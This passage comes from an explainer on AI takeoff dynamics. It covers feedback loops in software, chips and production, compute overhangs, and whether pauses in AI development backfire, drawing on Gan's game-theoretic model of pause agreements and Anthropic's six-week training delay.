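- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology being researched, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects easier coordination to bring a large one-off gain. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did.

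A related objection is that a large number of weaker researchers may not be able to replace a few excellent ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It proposes a model that separates AI's efficiency, or how much research it gets out of each unit of compute, from the share of research tasks it can do at all. Greater efficiency is like having more researchers, which doesn't help with a task that none of them can do.

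Hardly anyone has measured how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for the same length of time. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination could raise that limit.

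### AI that designs and builds chips

AI could also speed up the growth of hardware, a possibility the arguments so far have left out. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI chip designers. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories, chips and robots. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, AI will probably automate software research first and chip production last.

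Davidson and colleagues estimated how likely each loop would be to sustain accelerating progress if people did nothing to slow it. The last column gives the probability when the software loop and any loops listed above it work together.

| Loop | Main source of delay | By itself | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Making chips to new designs | 65% | 75% |
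| Chip production | Building factories | 80% | 90% |

For chip technology, they start with an *r* of about 5, measured against all investment in hardware research. They reduce this to 3 because people's work makes up perhaps 60% of that investment, then double it to 6 because better chips allow more capable AI as well as more copies. Finally, they cut it to about 4 because researchers have already made the easier improvements. They allow for a slightly lower value because current chip technology may be approaching physical limits, but this still leaves *r* well above 1.

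The argument about production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an *r* of 1 before any improvement in the robots. Better robots would raise *r*, and scarce minerals could lower it, though in the past new technology has more than made up for such shortages.

According to these estimates, the loop most likely to accelerate also has the longest delays. Suppose the first doubling of hardware takes two years and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the last. Growth would be faster than exponential, but a 32-fold increase would still take almost seven years. The starting pace is already high, though, as 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that the number of AI chips produced is doubling roughly every year.

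The loops can also strengthen one another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy where research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, where the model's output becomes infinite. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar economic loop, in which higher output pays for more compute and data, easing the shortages.

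Growth of this kind is concentrated at the end, so a takeoff that lasts six years in total could still look fast to someone who started measuring late. In the simplest curve that becomes infinite after six years, output doubles in the first three years, again in the next 18 months, and again in the nine months after that. The infinite endpoint can't be realistic, because Ord's minimum time for each round of improvement applies to chips at least as much as to software. He notes practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of faster chips, especially if it requires a new manufacturing method.

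Hardware growth also raises the compute ceiling. In the CES formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles research effort, whatever σ is. If σ is below 1 and AI labour is almost unlimited, research effort therefore grows in proportion to compute. After an initial jump, self-improvement would be limited to roughly the pace of hardware growth, much as Shulman and Sandberg expected when AGI software arrives early. Progress could be slower still if every useful experiment had to grow with the largest training runs, because companies might use up the new chips on bigger runs without being able to run more experiments.

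### How scarce compute would have to be

A shortage of experiments would prevent a fast software takeoff only if σ were fairly low. In Forethought's simulation, software progress must average six times its recent pace to fit three years of AI progress into one. With 900 times as much labour, equal weights and no other obstacles, that requires a σ of about 0.75, or somewhat more if ideas get harder to find. If σ were 0.5, research could at most double in speed, and three years of AI progress would still take about three years, even with unlimited AI labour. Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates of σ, 2.58 and roughly zero, are well above and well below 0.75.

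A shortage of compute to run the next system would cause a delay that depends on its size and on how fast hardware grows:

| Compute needed, relative to what is available | Growth of 28% a year | Doubling every year | Tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.4 years | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 10 times | 9 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 times | 18 years | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 28 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |

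The first column of delays uses Burtsev's rate, and the last uses a rate close to recent growth. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year. If that pace continued, a tenfold shortage would turn a takeoff of a few months into one of about two years, and a delay of ten years would require a shortage of nearly 60,000-fold. If better software also cut the compute needed 2.5-fold each year, a 100-fold shortage would last 2.3 years instead of 4.2.

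Even if AGI cost 1,000 times as much to run as today's models, one leading developer could probably run thousands of AI researchers on the chips it already has. A shortage of hardware to run them is therefore unlikely to slow the start of takeoff. A shortage of hardware for experiments is more likely to do so, because the AI researchers would have no more chips to test their ideas on than the people they replaced.

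## Whether pausing AI while chips accumulate speeds takeoff

If governments paused work on more capable AI for five years while factories kept making chips, AGI software would arrive five years later relative to the hardware. By the headroom formula, about 6 times as many copies could then run at the start if affordable compute doubled every two years, or about 1,000 times as many if it doubled every six months. By Shulman and Sandberg's argument, takeoff would therefore be more sudden than if nobody had paused.

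A pause could also cause a jump in AI's abilities well before AGI. When it ended, companies would have room to scale up training, and AI might gain several years' worth of ability in a few months. Some people conclude that a pause could be worse than steady progress, even for someone who cares only about safety.

### Altman's case for early AGI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this reasoning in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). He compared four futures, in which AGI comes soon or late and takeoff is fast or slow, and thought early AGI with a slow takeoff was the safest. He thought takeoff was more likely to be slow if AGI came soon, because there would be less of a compute overhang. He also thought short timelines would make coordination easier, and a slow takeoff would give people time to learn from experience how to make AI safe.

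Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz examined the idea in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023). As their title suggests, the takeoff has to be continuous as well as slow. A five-year takeoff could still include one week in which AI went from helping researchers to outclassing them, and the slow pace of the other years would do little to make that week safer.

Even if early AGI makes a smooth takeoff more likely, it leaves fewer years to prepare. The main question is whether the smoother takeoff is worth more than the lost preparation time.

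In early 2024, newspapers reported that Altman was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that this undercut OpenAI's safety case, since someone worried about spare hardware shouldn't try to create more of it.

Altman's two positions are compatible if AGI is hardware-limited. More chips would then make AGI arrive sooner, and the first system would still need about the largest training run its developer could afford. If AGI instead requires an algorithm nobody has found, more chips only increase the number of copies that could run once somebody finds it. Even if AGI is hardware-limited, the chips used to train it could be enough to run millions of copies, so building chips faster may leave less room to scale up training without keeping the number of copies small.

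### Would a pause backfire?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the best-known case against pausing in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on outdated models, make a fast takeoff more likely, and push research underground or to countries with looser rules.

Defenders of a pause reply that chips accumulate only if somebody pays for them. If companies couldn't train better models, they would order fewer chips, and manufacturers would build fewer factories and spend less on better chip designs. Others argue that people would still want chips to run existing models and for other uses such as video games.

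This disagreement is about how much of the demand for chips depends on future models. A ban on the largest training runs might have little direct effect on that demand, because final training runs use only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, or roughly 5% of all its compute. Demand for compute to run existing models was already growing faster than supply. A long ban on all AI research would affect demand more, because investors are paying for data centres partly because they expect much better AI.

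Another reply is that progress might not return to its old trend. After a pause, AI might quickly reach the level it would have had without the pause, or it might continue from where it stopped at the old rate. The outcome would probably be somewhere in between. A company whose last training run used 10²⁶ FLOP might be able to afford one of 10²⁸ FLOP, but it would have no experience of anything in between. If it did a run of 10²⁷ FLOP first, and each run took 100 days, it would need more than six months to use up the overhang.

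The effect of a pause depends on whether chips were the only thing holding progress back. If researchers also need to learn from each generation of models before they can build the next, a pause postpones most of that learning too. The transformer gives some support to this view, because its advantage grew with the size of the training run. But a ban on only the largest runs would let companies keep improving their methods on smaller ones.

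Defenders of a pause point out that it gains time. Suppose a takeoff is about to begin and would last two years, but a five-year pause would shorten it to six months. The pause would give people 60 more months before takeoff and 18 fewer during it. That trade is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is more than about three times as useful as a month before it.

Belrose would value the later months highly because researchers could then study the more capable models directly. Someone who expects a very short takeoff anyway has less to lose from a pause. But a pause that begins long before AGI may gain no time if progress then catches up completely. In that case, a five-year pause would delay AGI only if AGI would otherwise have arrived within those five years.

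### Overhangs in other technologies

If pauses usually cause sudden catch-up growth, there should be examples in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for them in two data collections, which together provided several hundred graphs. One had 135 entries, mostly on the cost and production of technologies over time, and the other had 21 case studies of technological progress.

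The study counted a technology as an example of overhang only if it showed a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. An important input also had to improve during the pause and drive the later growth. The study found no good examples.

The closest example was the land speed record, which made no significant progress from 1939, when industry turned to war production, until 1963. During that time, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, which became widely available to private buyers after 1958. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963, and the record rose very quickly for two years. It didn't quite return to its old trend before stalling again. AI Impacts notes that few people were trying to break the record because the cars had little economic or military value. If more had been at stake, someone might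 have put a jet engine in a car earlier.

Data rates in optical cables fit the pattern better, with a clear trend, a pause and a full recovery. But the pause was for technical reasons, as the next generation of cables needed three changes to work at once. AI Impacts therefore excluded the case as a precedent for an AI pause. It is more relevant to Shulman and Sandberg's original argument, in which software is late because it is difficult to write.

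AI Impacts also considered US Prohibition, which banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved, but found no usable data on production costs. People drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. The LessWrong discussion of the study, *are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, mentions the US Navy between the world wars as a possible partial example of overhang. But a navy's size depends mostly on international politics, and no other great power's navy showed the same pattern.

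AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are so uncommon:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under strict guidelines, some of which remain.
- A ban makes a technology less exciting, so investors and talented people go elsewhere and may not come back quickly.
- If a technology is a major customer for its own key input, pausing it also slows the input. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, but AI is a large part of the market for advanced chips.

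A reader of the AI Impacts study objected that progress in most technologies depends mainly on research specific to them, whereas progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. That would make AI more prone to overhang than almost any technology in the study.

The lack of examples is also weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because only technologies paused from outside while a crucial input kept improving can test the claim. Of the cases AI Impacts describes, the land speed record fits best, and it showed some catch-up growth. The study gives a good reason not to treat a post-pause jump as the default, but it can't show that a jump would be unlikely if chip production continued and governments lifted the ban all at once.

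### What a two-year pause does in Gan's model

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a pause, this takes 18 months. In simplified form, Gan's equation for capability research is

pace of progress = research productivity of current AI × √(compute used for research)

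Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. After a two-year pause there is 16 times as much compute, so research restarts at four times its old pace. The next table applies the same equation to pauses of different lengths, all beginning at the start of takeoff.

| Length of pause | Research pace at restart | Length of takeoff afterwards | Total delay to the end of takeoff |
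|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18 months | – |
| 1 year | 2 times | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 4 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 8 times | 3.6 months | 22 months |
| 5 years | 32 times | 1 month | 43 months |

On these assumptions, the overhang argument is right that a pause speeds up takeoff. A two-year pause cuts takeoff to just over a third of its length, and the shorter takeoff cancels out nearly half of the time the pause gained before takeoff began.

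In Gan's model, pausing is nevertheless safer than racing if both leading countries take part. If they race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. A joint pause during which safety research continues reduces that chance to 27% if the pause lasts one year and 7% if it lasts two. For these figures, Gan assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes too, the risk is still 79% with a two-year pause.

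The risk falls in Gan's model because safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the ordinary rate reduces the danger at every later level of capability by 64%, whether the available AI is weak or strong. Belrose would reject this assumption, since she thinks safety research needs capable models to study. The model also has no separate penalty for speed. Part of the danger depends on how far capability rises and part on how long dangerous systems are in use, so a faster takeoff does harm only by leaving less time for safety research. The model therefore assumes an answer to the main question dividing the two sides.

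### Why an agreement might not last

Growing compute could also weaken an agreement to pause. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

Suppose both countries pause, and the follower later starts a secret programme. After two years, it could catch up in 5.74 months because it would have more compute. The follower's own research is four times as fast, but the catch-up time falls by only about half because, in the model, compute doesn't speed up copying.

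The leader therefore has less and less time to notice the programme and respond. Gan's example assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats without being stopped in time gets 3.2, and one that the other side catches in time gets 1.0. If inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond, cheating doesn't pay as long as

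*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ÷ *w* ≈ 0.383 ÷ *w*

A shorter response time requires more monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The required monitoring reaches this maximum when *w* is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that value 18.9 months into the pause, and after that the countries can no longer support the agreement voluntarily.

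The date is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the date falls to month 10.9. When Gan uses the takeoff model's catastrophe risks instead of the milder ones in the example, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. It fails at first because a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't carry out its threat to restart.

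Gan calculates how the catch-up time shrinks, but most of the inputs are assumptions. These include the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the growth of compute, the square-root relationship and the leader's response time, which is fixed at 12 months. The follower's six-month lag, its 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month takeoff come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. Yet the leader would still finish takeoff first if it waited out a three-year pause while the follower cheated from the beginning.

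These results bear on Plan A, a proposal that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited ones. The five-year pause is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, although it begins at a higher level of capability. Plan A would probably need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or slower growth in compute. Gan finds that a verified commitment by both countries to do equal safety research would extend the example agreement to month 25.5.

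Gan's model treats the growth of compute as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a pause would reduce demand for chips. If the countries also stopped adding chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months, and the agreement would no longer fail for this reason.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a much smaller pause in November 2026. The company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, that companies must improve their models' capabilities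 more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

Such a short delay can have little effect on chip production, because manufacturers are already filling their orders and Anthropic's competitors also want the chips. It also creates only a small overhang. If Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year, as its spending has, the company will have about 17% more after six weeks. If training efficiency also improves 6.3-fold a year, the delayed run could use about 45% more effective compute than one that started in November. That is far less than the 300-fold increase in training compute between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

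The delay may not postpone dangerous capabilities by much either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, which the group considers slightly too low. The postponement is presumably short mainly because staff can keep testing ideas and improving existing models, then use what they learn when training starts. In Gan's model, even a complete six-week stop to capability research at the start of takeoff would delay its end by only about 15 days, because compute would keep growing.

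Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because a six-week delay could eliminate much of Anthropic's lead over competitors while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait could have a larger effect than the six-week training delay because it would apply to each new model.

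Amodei proposes that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months in the AI Futures Project's model. The delay is this short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, prefers this kind of wait to a delay in training, partly because delaying training creates an algorithmic overhang. Researchers would go on finding better methods and then use them all in the next model. If training continues during the wait, the methods go into models one at a time.

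### Stopping training, research or chips

The effect of a longer pause depends on what it stops. Gan's model doesn't separate training runs from other research, but its main equation can be used to compare two-year pauses in research and in hardware growth. Each policy in the table begins at the start of takeoff.

| Policy for two years | Length of takeoff | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
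| No pause | 18 months | – |
| Stop capability research while compute doubles every 6 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| Stop capability research while compute doubles every 12 months | 11 months | 17 months |
| Stop both capability research and hardware growth | 18 months | 24 months |
| Stop hardware growth only | 30 months | 12 months |

(The lengths exclude any time when research is stopped.)

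Stopping research and stopping hardware growth delay the end of takeoff by almost the same amount, but stopping research makes takeoff faster, while stopping hardware growth makes it slower. A research pause brings two years of little AI progress, followed by a takeoff of six or seven months. If hardware growth stops instead, AI keeps improving and takeoff lasts two and a half years. Someone who agrees with Belrose about the value of working with capable models should therefore prefer a limit on hardware. However, the model may overstate the benefit of that option because compute is the only research input it includes.

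A hardware limit would also have practical advantages. TSMC makes most AI chips, and inspectors would find a chip factory much more easily than a new algorithm. Lost production is hard to make up quickly. But a worldwide freeze would not immediately stop every developer from growing, since a company like OpenAI could still outbid other users for existing chips. It also would not prevent anyone from discovering a method that needed far fewer chips.

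Hardware and algorithms can still improve under a limit on the size of training runs. Suppose governments cap runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and training efficiency rises 6.3-fold a year. After two years, a run at the cap could produce a model that would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the cap began. Progress might be slower, because many past improvements worked best in larger runs. But the cap would give researchers a strong reason to look for methods that do more with limited compute, and some of those methods might work even better once the cap was lifted.

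A ban on all capability research would close that loophole but would be harder to enforce, because small experiments are easy to hide. Lifland nevertheless wants something close to it. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an agreement such as Plan A, and resume slowly only if China refused.

Whatever a pause covers, governments could prevent much of the jump at the end by lifting the restrictions gradually. In Gan's example, companies use half their compute for capability research before the pause. After two years their total compute has grown 16-fold, so they could restart research at the old pace with about 3% of it, and governments could raise that share in steps. Lifland also favours a limit on the compute that companies use for AI research. The rest of the chips would still exist, though, and a company or country that broke the limit could immediately do research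 at four times the permitted pace.
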